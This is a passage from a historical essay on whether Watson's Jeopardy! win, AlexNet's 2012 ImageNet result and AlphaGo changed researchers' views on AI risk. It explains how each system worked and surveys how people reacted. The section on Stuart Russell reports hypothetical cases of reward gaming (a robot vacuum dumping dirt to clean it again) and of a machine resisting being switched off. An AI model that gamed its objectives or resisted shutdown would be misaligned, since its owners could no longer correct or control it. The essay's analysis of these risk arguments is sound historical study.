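Watson then combined each answer's scores into one estimate of how likely it was to be correct. It had learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers. Finally, it used its confidence in the best answer and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz.

The confidence estimate mattered a great deal. A system that can answer 40 of every 100 clues gets 40% right if it attempts them all. If its confidence is perfectly accurate and it attempts only the 50 clues it is surest of, it gets 40 of them right, or 80%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, it would still get only 40% of those 50 right.

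IBM's previous question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation, got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. By 2010, Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right. In his record run of 74 wins in 2004, Ken Jennings answered 62% of clues on average and got 92% of those right. His figures are not directly comparable with Watson's, because he could answer only when he won the race to the buzzer.

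Some of the reasons for dismissing Deep Blue applied less to Watson. Watson coped with ordinary language, and it learned part of its skill from examples, as Simon and Munakata had recommended in 1997. It was also less narrow, since with some adaptation the same design got 67% of questions right on a different standard test of question answering. But about 20 people had spent three years assembling it from more than 100 techniques. Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose question-answering methods IBM drew on, recognised many of them. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), he said that IBM had executed them "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did".

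### The match and the buzzer

IBM planned Watson's match as deliberately as it had planned Deep Blue's. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, lists capturing the broader imagination with "The Next Deep Blue" among the project's aims. IBM had denied in 1997 that Deep Blue used AI, but its Watson researchers described their design in AAAI's magazine and presented the contest as a challenge for AI.

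The contestants played at an IBM laboratory in January 2011, in front of the company's executives and clients, and the match aired over three evenings in February. Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson was tied with Brad Rutter at $5,000 after the first evening, pulled far ahead on the second, and finished with more than three times either opponent's total.

Watson's best-known mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities", on a clue about a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, but with so little confidence that it bet only $947. David Ferrucci, who led the team, explained that Watson gave the category title little weight because titles are often a poor guide to the kind of answer required. Katz thought such blunders showed that Watson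 was not capable of anything like human cognition.

People disagreed about whether the buzzer gave Watson an unfair advantage. A light tells contestants when they may buzz, and anyone who presses too early is briefly locked out. Jennings and Rutter were good at anticipating the light. Watson did not anticipate it, but when its confidence was high it could press the button within about 10 milliseconds of the signal, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. Jennings wrote in Slate that he could not beat Watson on speed, though he and Rutter both told Markoff that the advantage was not necessarily unfair. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) was less forgiving, writing that nobody needs a repeated demonstration that computers react faster than people.

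The objection is fair about Watson's margin of victory, since its speed on the buzzer probably turned a contest between good players into a rout. But speed can't explain why Watson also answered well in earlier tests, when nobody was competing for the buzzer.

### Did Watson understand anything?

Philosophers and linguists mostly returned to the question that had dominated discussion of Deep Blue. The linguist Noam Chomsky had dismissed Watson before the broadcast. "I'm not impressed by a bigger steamroller," he said in an interview quoted in Make's *IBM's Watson vs Humans, Noam Chomsky, Stephen Wolfram* (2011). He added that Watson understood nothing and was a device to sell computers. In a reaction quoted in Outside the Beltway's *More on Watson*, the philosopher Alva Noë compared Watson to an ant, which knows nothing about the public health risks of decomposition.

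The best-known argument for this position is John Searle's "Chinese Room". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* introduces it by mentioning the machine victories at chess and *Jeopardy!* Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. The person receives Chinese symbols and looks up which symbols to send back, and the replies seem fluent to people outside. Since the person still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, which would mean that Watson could win every game without understanding any of the clues.

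Searle later drew a conclusion about danger too, in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers killing us by themselves is "not a real danger", because they would have no motivation or agency. This seems much too quick, because what a machine does can matter a great deal even if it understands nothing. Watson won the Jeopardy! prize without wanting it in any sense that Searle would accept.

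People who built AI systems were more impressed, but they were not worried either. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, asked who would have thought this possible 20 years earlier. Stephen Wolfram, who had built his own question-answering system, suggested connecting the next Watson to it. When people asked Ferrucci whether Watson was HAL from *2001*, he told Markoff that his model was the helpful computer in *Star Trek*. Even Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build machines with general intelligence and expected superhuman ones eventually, wrote in IEET's *Watson* that the system was much closer to "a supercharged search engine" than to a "prototype robot overlord". He thought its technologies would probably play some part when such machines arrived.

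Goertzel noted that Kurzweil had written glowingly about Watson. Kurzweil had long predicted a singularity by 2045, so the win fitted what he already believed. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, published a rebuttal. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI would need the right software as well as faster hardware. Getting that software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. He thought a sufficient understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science. Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about when such machines would arrive, which left open whether they would be dangerous.

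### A worry about work

Jennings made the most famous joke about the match when he wrote on his screen, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." His article in *Slate* ended with another, about Watson becoming sentient and working out the nuclear launch codes. His serious point was about jobs. IBM wanted to use similar software in medical diagnosis, business analysis and technical support, and Jennings described himself and Rutter as the first "knowledge-industry workers" the new machines had put out of work.

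Other commentators took up the same theme. *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* (Ford, 2011), published during the week of the broadcast, asked whether computers would soon compete for jobs that depend on knowledge. Later that year, *Race Against the Machine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, gave the fullest account of this worry, arguing that computers were making inroads in areas where people had felt safe.

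They explained the suddenness with an old story about the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains in total, while the last square alone holds 2⁶³, or about nine billion billion. They argued that computing power had been doubling for decades, so further doublings could now produce results that surprised everyone. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), who took part in an MIT symposium on the book's theme that October, gave Watson as an example of such a breakthrough. On the day of the symposium, Watson beat teams of business students from Harvard and MIT in an exhibition match at Harvard.

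But Watson was hardly the main evidence for the argument. When Brynjolfsson described the problem to MIT Technology Review, he cited economic statistics showing record productivity, falling median income and fewer jobs. Watson gave these numbers the kind of push that Kingdon described, by doing something on television that looked like office work. *The Second Machine Age*, their next book, still used Watson as an example, putting winning at *Jeopardy!* alongside driving cars and diagnosing diseases.

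The AAAI panel had discussed job losses in 2009, so even this concern was not new to researchers. It is also quite different from concern about losing control, because machines could take over a great deal of work while doing exactly what their owners wanted.

### Did anyone change their mind?

None of the researchers and philosophers quoted here said in the two years after the match that it had made them more worried about advanced AI. Chomsky had given his opinion before the match, and Searle and Kurzweil used arguments that were much older than Watson. Someone less prominent may have become worried without publishing anything, but a large shift among researchers would probably have left more evidence.

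There was little or no collective response either. The MIT symposium was about productivity and employment. In 2012 an academic collection reprinted the AAAI panel's report, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, which is weak evidence that Watson had not prompted the chairs to write a more worried one. Horvitz launched a much longer project in 2014, the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, and traced its roots to the 2008–09 panel.

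Watson's win looks more like a symbol than a cause of changed views. News coverage of AI had begun to rise in late 2009, more than a year before the match, and people later cited the win in support of views they held on other grounds. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell included it in a list of landmarks when they warned about advanced AI in 2014. Slashdot's *Don't Worry About the Singularity, We Can't Even Copy an Amoeba* (2014) quotes Noë using it for the opposite purpose, arguing that Watson "answered no questions" and that people had merely used it to play, as they use clocks to tell the time.

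The best evidence that Watson had some effect on researchers comes from Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their outlook and that more of them now saw human-level AI approaching. He was well placed to compare the two periods, although he was summarising his colleagues' views rather than surveying them. The slides mention Watson once, as an example of the large engineering teams that were speeding up progress. Selman attributed the change in outlook mainly to machines starting to see and hear after more than fifty years.

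## Did the 2012 ImageNet result lead to the warnings of 2014 and 2015?

Neural networks brought about the change Selman described when he wrote that machines had started to see. Most computer-vision researchers had a low opinion of them until the autumn of 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. In 2014 several prominent scientists publicly warned about advanced AI, and in January 2015 leading AI researchers signed an open letter asking for research to keep AI beneficial. Hardly anyone who gave these warnings mentioned the ImageNet win, though it may have led to them.

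### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million web photographs that Fei-Fei Li's research group paid people online to label. An annual contest using part of the collection began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part. Each team trained a program on the same 1.2 million pictures, in 1,000 categories, and then ran it on 150,000 new ones. The program could make up to five guesses about each picture, and its "top-five error" was the share of pictures for which every guess was wrong.

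*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives 25.8% as the best error rate in the ImageNet contest's first two years, when nobody entered a deep neural network (one with many layers). The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, so the established methods seem to have stalled. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won that year with an error rate of 15.3%. They describe their system, now called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

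Some histories give 16.4% instead, the error rate when the team averaged the predictions of five networks. Adding two networks that had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures lowered it to 15.3%. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

### How AlexNet learned

A neural network has many simple units arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. In AlexNet, a unit passed on the total if it was positive and passed on zero otherwise. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 would get a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so it would pass on 0. If the second weight were 0.5, it would pass on 2.5. AlexNet's first layer received the colours of the picture's pixels, and its last layer produced 1,000 numbers, the probability of each category.

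The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. After each small batch of pictures, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the errors in the last layer and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect them. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* stresses that each change is very small and that accuracy comes from repeating the process a vast number of times. AlexNet had 60 million weights and went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times in batches of 128, which made more than 800,000 rounds of adjustment. The training took five or six days on two consumer graphics processors sold for video games.

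A network with so many weights can do well on its training pictures and badly on new ones. The team reduced this problem by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers each time they trained the network on a picture, so that no unit could depend on particular others.

AlexNet's designers chose its structure, but it learned from examples which features to detect in an image. Its first layer came to respond to edges at different angles and to blobs of colour, and later layers combined such features into more complicated ones. By contrast, IBM's engineers had programmed most of Deep Blue's chess features by hand, and Watson's team had spent years assembling separate techniques.

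### Why specialists took notice

At the time, most vision researchers thought that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. Krizhevsky and his colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, because a system that learned everything from data gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Neural networks had also disappointed researchers before. Backpropagation had excited them in the 1980s, but networks with many layers proved very hard to train. According to the Toronto team, those networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone then had.

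How AlexNet won mattered more for the future than its impressive margin of victory. The team's results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it for longer, and they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets to become available." In 1997 McCarthy had complained that faster hardware let chess programmers avoid learning anything about intelligence. With AlexNet, faster hardware let the program learn more, and there was no obvious reason this would work only for photographs.

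Sceptics reasonably asked whether the method would work on other problems, such as finding several objects in one picture. Within a year or two, other groups had shown that it did. Only one entry in the 2012 contest used deep learning, but by 2014 nearly all did. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The classification contest ended in 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%.

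The public heard much less about the ImageNet result. The *New York Times* put deep learning on its front page that November, but *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) did not mention the team's win. Markoff reported that Hinton's students had won a contest to identify promising drug molecules, that a Swiss program had beaten people at recognising German traffic signs the year before, and that a Microsoft executive had given a talk in English while a computer translated it aloud into Chinese. Hinton told him that the approach "scales beautifully" and that researchers basically just had to keep making it bigger and faster. The dangers Markoff raised were robots replacing workers and cheaper surveillance. According to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, the first deep-learning products, in 2012, were for understanding speech, and applications for identifying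 what is in a picture followed shortly afterwards.

Companies quickly saw the method's value. Hinton left for Google, LeCun went to run Facebook's AI laboratory, and Google bought DeepMind early in 2014. ImageNet was therefore a striking event for specialists. It changed their work within Birkland's two years, but did not necessarily change their concerns about AI.

### David Krueger's afternoon

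At least one person, David Krueger, says that AlexNet alarmed him. In late 2012 he was giving up on a career as a musician and looking for something to study. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of his years arguing about AI risk, he recalls watching Hinton's online course on neural networks. He had first heard of them in a short lecture in 2009, which ended with the conventional wisdom that they didn't work, but he learned from the course that they did. He had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and now it seemed more like a couple of decades. He decided that same afternoon to join a deep-learning group.

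This is close to what a focusing event would look like, with some qualifications. Krueger says he was even more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time and made up plausible new words. He had already worried that AI would eventually replace people, so the course mainly changed his timeline. He was not yet an AI researcher. He wrote the memoir more than ten years later, although he had briefly given the same account of his timeline in the 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*.

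Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in what was then perhaps the world's best deep learning group. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

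These researchers knew exactly what AlexNet had done, because their own method had won. If the result were enough to make a well-informed person worry about losing control of AI, they should have been among the first to worry.

Yoshua Bengio, the third of the deep learning pioneers, was one of Krueger's supervisors. In 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set off a lot of alarmed press coverage. Krueger recalls that Bengio attributed the concerns to people reading "too much science fiction" and went on Radio Canada to play them down. Krueger objected on the group's mailing list, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 11 from Bengio. Krueger thinks researchers engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. If so, the argument in Montreal started because of the book rather than any technical result.

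Bengio and Hinton became publicly alarmed only in 2023, after ChatGPT. By then, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* could introduce Hinton as a man with "very serious concerns". In 2012, the method they had defended through decades of neglect had just begun to work, so it would have been odd for them to start warning people about it then.

Krueger's own, broader explanation is that after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had limited themselves to specific tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded at replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed that the outsiders were ignorant. A researcher with those habits could see AlexNet as a great advance in labelling photographs without connecting it to human extinction.

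### Why Stuart Russell spoke out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the most prominent AI researcher to give warnings in these years. The first edition of his standard AI textbook, published in 1994, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he explained that people in the field hadn't seemed to be thinking about that question much. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most of them weren't interested in the long-term effects of their work.

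In February 2014 Russell spoke to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator looking into the risks of AI. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), record his view that the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years. He said that progress had sped up in many parts of AI, and that even a marginal improvement could be worth billions of dollars. He did not single out ImageNet in the notes. He also said that colleagues sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology.

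By the spring of 2015 Russell had a favourite example. DeepMind had built a neural network that learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people, given only the screen image and the goal of raising the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he told *Quanta*. The system combined deep learning with learning from rewards, so AlexNet's success may have influenced Russell indirectly. His slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, also listed deep learning in speech and vision among the field's rapid advances. But he did not think that labelling pictures brought machines very close to human intelligence. He later told Ford, in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, that the ability to tell Dalmatians from bowls of cherries was "only a very small part" of what AI needs.

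Russell's main argument did not depend on any milestone. Suppose someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its container onto the floor. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The owner wanted a clean floor but asked for something slightly different. Such a mistake is more dangerous with a more capable machine, which is better at getting what its instructions literally reward. The machine may also resist being switched off, since that would keep it from finishing the task. A researcher could have accepted this argument in 1994, but faster progress added a reason to work on the problem right away.

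Russell also had a remedy, inverse reinforcement learning, which was older than AlexNet. With this technique, a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. For example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should infer that people value coffee. Russell had published on the technique in 1998, and by 2015 he was proposing it as a way to give machines human values. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which an existing solution is attached to a new problem.

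### What the warnings cited

If ImageNet had directly caused the warnings, we would expect the people who wrote them to use it as evidence. The first widely read warning was a 2014 article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, which took its cue from the film *Transcendence*. Bostrom's book came out a few months later, and *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of him, describes some of the book's evidence. The open letter followed in January 2015 and now appears as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It came with a longer paper of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), which set out what researchers could work on.

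| Warning | Achievements it cites |
| --- | --- |
| Russell's conversation with GiveWell, February 2014 | None by name, only faster progress in many subareas |
| Article in The Independent, 2014 | Self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!*, Siri, Google Now, Cortana |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014, as The New Yorker describes it | Games from chess to Scrabble, and Eurisko, a program that won a naval war game in 1981 |
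| Open letter and priorities paper, January 2015 | Speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion, question answering |
| Russell's interview with Quanta Magazine, April 2015 | DeepMind's Atari player, face recognition, phone assistants, self-driving cars |

The newspaper article is weak evidence either way. Its readers had phones and had probably heard of Watson, but few would have known about a photo-labelling contest, so the four scientists had good reason to leave it out even if it had impressed them. They called their examples "merely symptoms" of an arms race in information technology, which suggests that the investment in that race worried them more than any one result.

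The open letter is more informative because its audience was other researchers. It lists image classification as one of six successes and attributes them all to shared theory, more data and more processing power. It does not mention neural networks. Of the other five successes, question answering was Watson's field, and walking robots had little to do with labelling photographs. Deep learning had improved speech recognition, but alongside AlexNet rather than because of it. Markoff reported as early as November 2012 that Microsoft's new speech software made 30% fewer errors than earlier versions.

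Bostrom's interest in the subject is also much older than the contest. He wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s. Around the time of the AAAI panel in 2009, he was working on a book about threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI kept growing until he made it a book of its own. In it he used the example of Eurisko, which, after ten thousand practice matches, fielded thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them as cannon fodder. The program won the national tournament two years running, the second time by sinking its own damaged vessels. Eurisko was crude by the standards of 2014, but Bostrom chose it because, unlike AlexNet, it illustrated how a machine could pursue a goal in ways its designers wouldn't expect.

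### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with threats to human survival, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people who had worried about advanced AI for years. Tegmark told *The New Yorker* that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Russell drafted the open letter that came out of the meeting. On January 11, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the letter had over 70 signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. By the time the priorities paper appeared in *AI Magazine* later that year, nearly 7,000 people had signed.

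The list includes Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Sutskever, as well as Horvitz, Selman and Mitchell from the sceptical panel of 2009. This collective act goes well beyond anything that followed Deep Blue or Watson.

But the letter was easy to sign. It calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that they do what people want, which an AI researcher would have little reason to oppose. It does not state that AI might kill everyone. Bengio signed it, even though Krueger remembers him sending his group an article that criticised it. Another signatory, Oren Etzioni, had used the term "Frankenstein complex" to dismiss dystopian views of AI. At most, the signatures show that thousands of people thought the subject worth studying.

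About half of the research agenda in the priorities paper concerns the long term, including machines that resist being switched off and machines that rewrite themselves. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared this work to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They did not cite a breakthrough to justify it. Their argument required only a non-negligible chance that researchers would build human-level AI in the foreseeable future, and they doubted that anyone could confidently rule that out. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that made it possible. Because their argument rests on how badly experts predict, it would have been about as good in 2005, seven years before the ImageNet result.

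Money probably had a large effect on what happened next. Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied. Some of them may have become worried about AI's risks, but researchers also apply for grants because they need funding. *The New Yorker* found that most researchers who had started to think about the effects of their work were dealing with nearer-term problems, such as privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom was dismayed because he feared these would displace concern about the longer term.

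### Did ImageNet cause the shift?

The claim that the ImageNet result itself changed researchers' minds about risk is easy to confuse with the claim that it helped start a run of progress, which made researchers readier to listen to people who were already worried.

The first claim does badly on the three tests. Vision researchers had changed their methods by the autumn of 2014, but Krueger is the only person here who names AlexNet as a reason for alarm, and he was an outsider when he saw it. Russell felt more urgency by February 2014, but he had been concerned for 20 years and gave other reasons. The open letter came a few months too late for the two-year window. More importantly, its signatories mentioned image classification only in a list and did not point to the contest.

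There is better evidence for the second claim. Selman recalled the mood in 2009 as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In 2015 Russell told *The New Yorker* that almost all the colleagues he spoke to had seen progress they didn't expect. His own example was a video of a four-legged robot recovering its balance after a kick, so he wasn't thinking only of neural networks.

Mitchell gave the clearest account of how success in vision could change a researcher's expectations. He reasoned that if the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, such as one for smell and another for recognising faces, researchers are very far from building anything like it, but they may be much closer if it combines a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks, and Mitchell no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were gaping holes in what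 the field knew. His view of how hard human-level AI will be had changed, but he did not say that this made him more afraid of it.

Others saw the same progress without changing their minds. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research to describe what is in a picture. A month later Google announced a network that already produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network was only associating words with objects and did not understand what it saw, though he granted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong.

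Some of the progress also came from outside ImageNet. The traffic-sign result came a year before AlexNet, and speech recognition was improving at the same time. Everyone had access to the same graphics processors and growing collections of data, so deep learning would probably have taken over within a few years without the Toronto team's entry. The team made this happen sooner in computer vision and left very little doubt about deep learning's effectiveness.

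Progress alone would not have produced an open letter either. In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework, and he suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers to create one. Eleven months later a larger meeting took place and a research agenda was published, and funding soon followed. Russell, Bostrom and Tegmark fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs. Deep learning had made their colleagues more willing to believe that human-level AI was possible, but these three supplied the argument that it could be dangerous and a list of things to do about it.

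## What did AlphaGo's win in 2016 change, and for whom?

By the time AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, thousands of people had signed the open letter on beneficial AI, which was already fourteen months old. So the win can't have started researchers' interest in the risks of advanced AI, though it could have strengthened it. It had an obvious effect in South Korea, where the president announced a large fund for AI research two days after the last game and newspapers ran frightened headlines about the machine. AI researchers were surprised and impressed, but few of those who commented said they were afraid.

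### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, compared with 35⁸⁰ in chess. It is also very hard to write a formula that shows who is ahead mid-game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind dealt with both problems. It used the kind of neural networks that had won the ImageNet contest and treated the board as a small picture. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, was a co-author.

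The team first trained a network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. For any position, the network estimated how likely an expert was to make each legal move. Its top choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group.

A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After a win, the training program made every move the network had chosen in that game slightly more likely, and after a loss slightly less likely. Each weight ρ changes in proportion to z × ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ, where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This also rewards bad moves in games the network won, but over many games good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do. The improved network beat the original in more than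 80% of their games.

Next, the team trained a "value network" to predict the winner from a position. They first trained it on whole human games, but consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, and the two errors became almost equal, at about 0.23.

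During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure earlier Go programs had also used, to simulate many ways the game could continue. At each step, a simulation followed the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the imitation network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. For example, if move A has averaged 0.50 over nine tries with P = 0.4, move B has averaged 0.48 over two tries with P = 0.3, and the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N), then A scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 and B scores 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58, so the next simulation tries B. As the search tries a move more often, the move's bonus shrinks and its score depends more on its average result.

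When a simulation reached the edge of what the search had explored, AlphaGo scored the position in two ways and averaged the results. The value network estimated the outcome, and a much faster but cruder program played the game out to the end. If the estimate was 0.6 and the quick game ended in a loss (−1), the position scored −0.2. After the simulations, AlphaGo played the move they had tried most often.

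The network trained to imitate people proposed better moves for AlphaGo's search than the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play was still essential because it supplied the games that the value network learned from.

AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and it learned to judge them from examples instead of using a formula engineers had written by hand. Two of the main reasons researchers had given for dismissing Deep Blue's win in 1997 therefore no longer applied. But AlphaGo was as narrow as Deep Blue, since it could only play Go, and it needed a lot of hardware. The version that played its first professional opponent ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

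### The matches

That opponent was Fan Hui, who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, and many people had thought this was at least a decade away.

Fan Hui was well below the best players in the world. Before AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, top professionals, including Lee himself, had been confident that humans would win overwhelmingly, according to Lynn, a University of British Columbia researcher who wrote about the match as it happened.

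AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became the most famous of the match. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported that day that many commentators had suspected some of AlphaGo's moves were errors. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls in the anniversary article *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone from move 37 was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. The imitation network first steered AlphaGo's search towards moves a person might play, but that preference faded as simulations accumulated, so the search could still choose a move that a person would be unlikely to play.

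Lee won the fourth game. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a running account of the match, attributes the win to a brilliant 78th move by Lee and a mistake AlphaGo made immediately afterwards. AlphaGo won the fifth game after 280 moves.

### What AI researchers said

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, asked AI researchers about both results. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected four reactions to the January announcement. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but had not expected it so soon, and that the methods seemed general enough to use outside games. Bart Selman called it a more significant advance in AI than Deep Blue because it was the first clear combination of deep learning with search. Stuart Russell found it very impressive but wasn't sure it was as big an event as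 Kasparov's defeat, since Fan Hui was not the world champion. Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher who had co-founded the institute, said many experts had not expected it within the next decade. None of the four talked about danger, although the institute existed partly because of concern about the dangers of AI.

In *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), published after the March match, Russell explained that none of AlphaGo's ingredients was radically new. Researchers had thought about searching through chess moves since 1913 and had developed learning from rewards in the 1950s. Russell had hoped that Go would force them to write programs that divide up the board as people do, which McCarthy had found missing from computer chess. AlphaGo won without doing this. Russell concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought" and said he was glad the result "wasn't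 5-0".

Within a week of the match, Krakovna gave the same fact as a reason to expect general AI sooner. If combining known techniques could produce such a large advance, then perhaps fewer breakthroughs remained than people had believed. But both she and Russell were already concerned about AI risk before AlphaGo's win. She had helped to found an organisation concerned with it two years earlier, and he had worried about it since the 1990s.

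Conn reported that AI researchers weren't worried that AlphaGo's development would soon lead to the destruction of humanity, but that "the subject of jobs" was "another story". Even Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, who did not worry about extinction, worried about employment. The article is limited evidence that researchers were calm, because it quotes only two of them and hardly anyone could have thought that a Go program would soon destroy humanity. A researcher could reject that idea and still have become more worried about the machines of the 2030s. However, the institute had good reason to publicise such a change, and the article does not report one.

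### Was it a step towards general AI?

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, strongly disagreed with people who thought AI needed no more big breakthroughs. In March 2016 he wrote that if intelligence were a cake, learning from labelled examples would be the icing and learning from rewards only the cherry. He said nobody knew how to make the cake itself, by which he meant learning about the world without labels or rewards. He had a good point, since later language models gained most of their abilities by predicting ordinary text. But researchers found that method within a few years, so his argument was a poor reason to expect a long wait.

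Commentators outside the field made other objections. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser complained of "near-apocalyptic hubris" in the coverage, and pointed out in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* that one ranking placed Lee only fifth in the world. Lee's ranking mattered less after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

Some writers denied that AlphaGo was intelligent. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) collects several examples. Meredith Broussard argued that it was not intelligent because it was not conscious, and Kate Crawford described its surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec regards these as cases of the "AI effect", the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it. Before 2016 people thought that Go required creative intuition, and afterwards they called it just a game. One could equally dismiss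 Lee's play as mere neurochemistry. McDermott had defended Deep Blue in much the same way.

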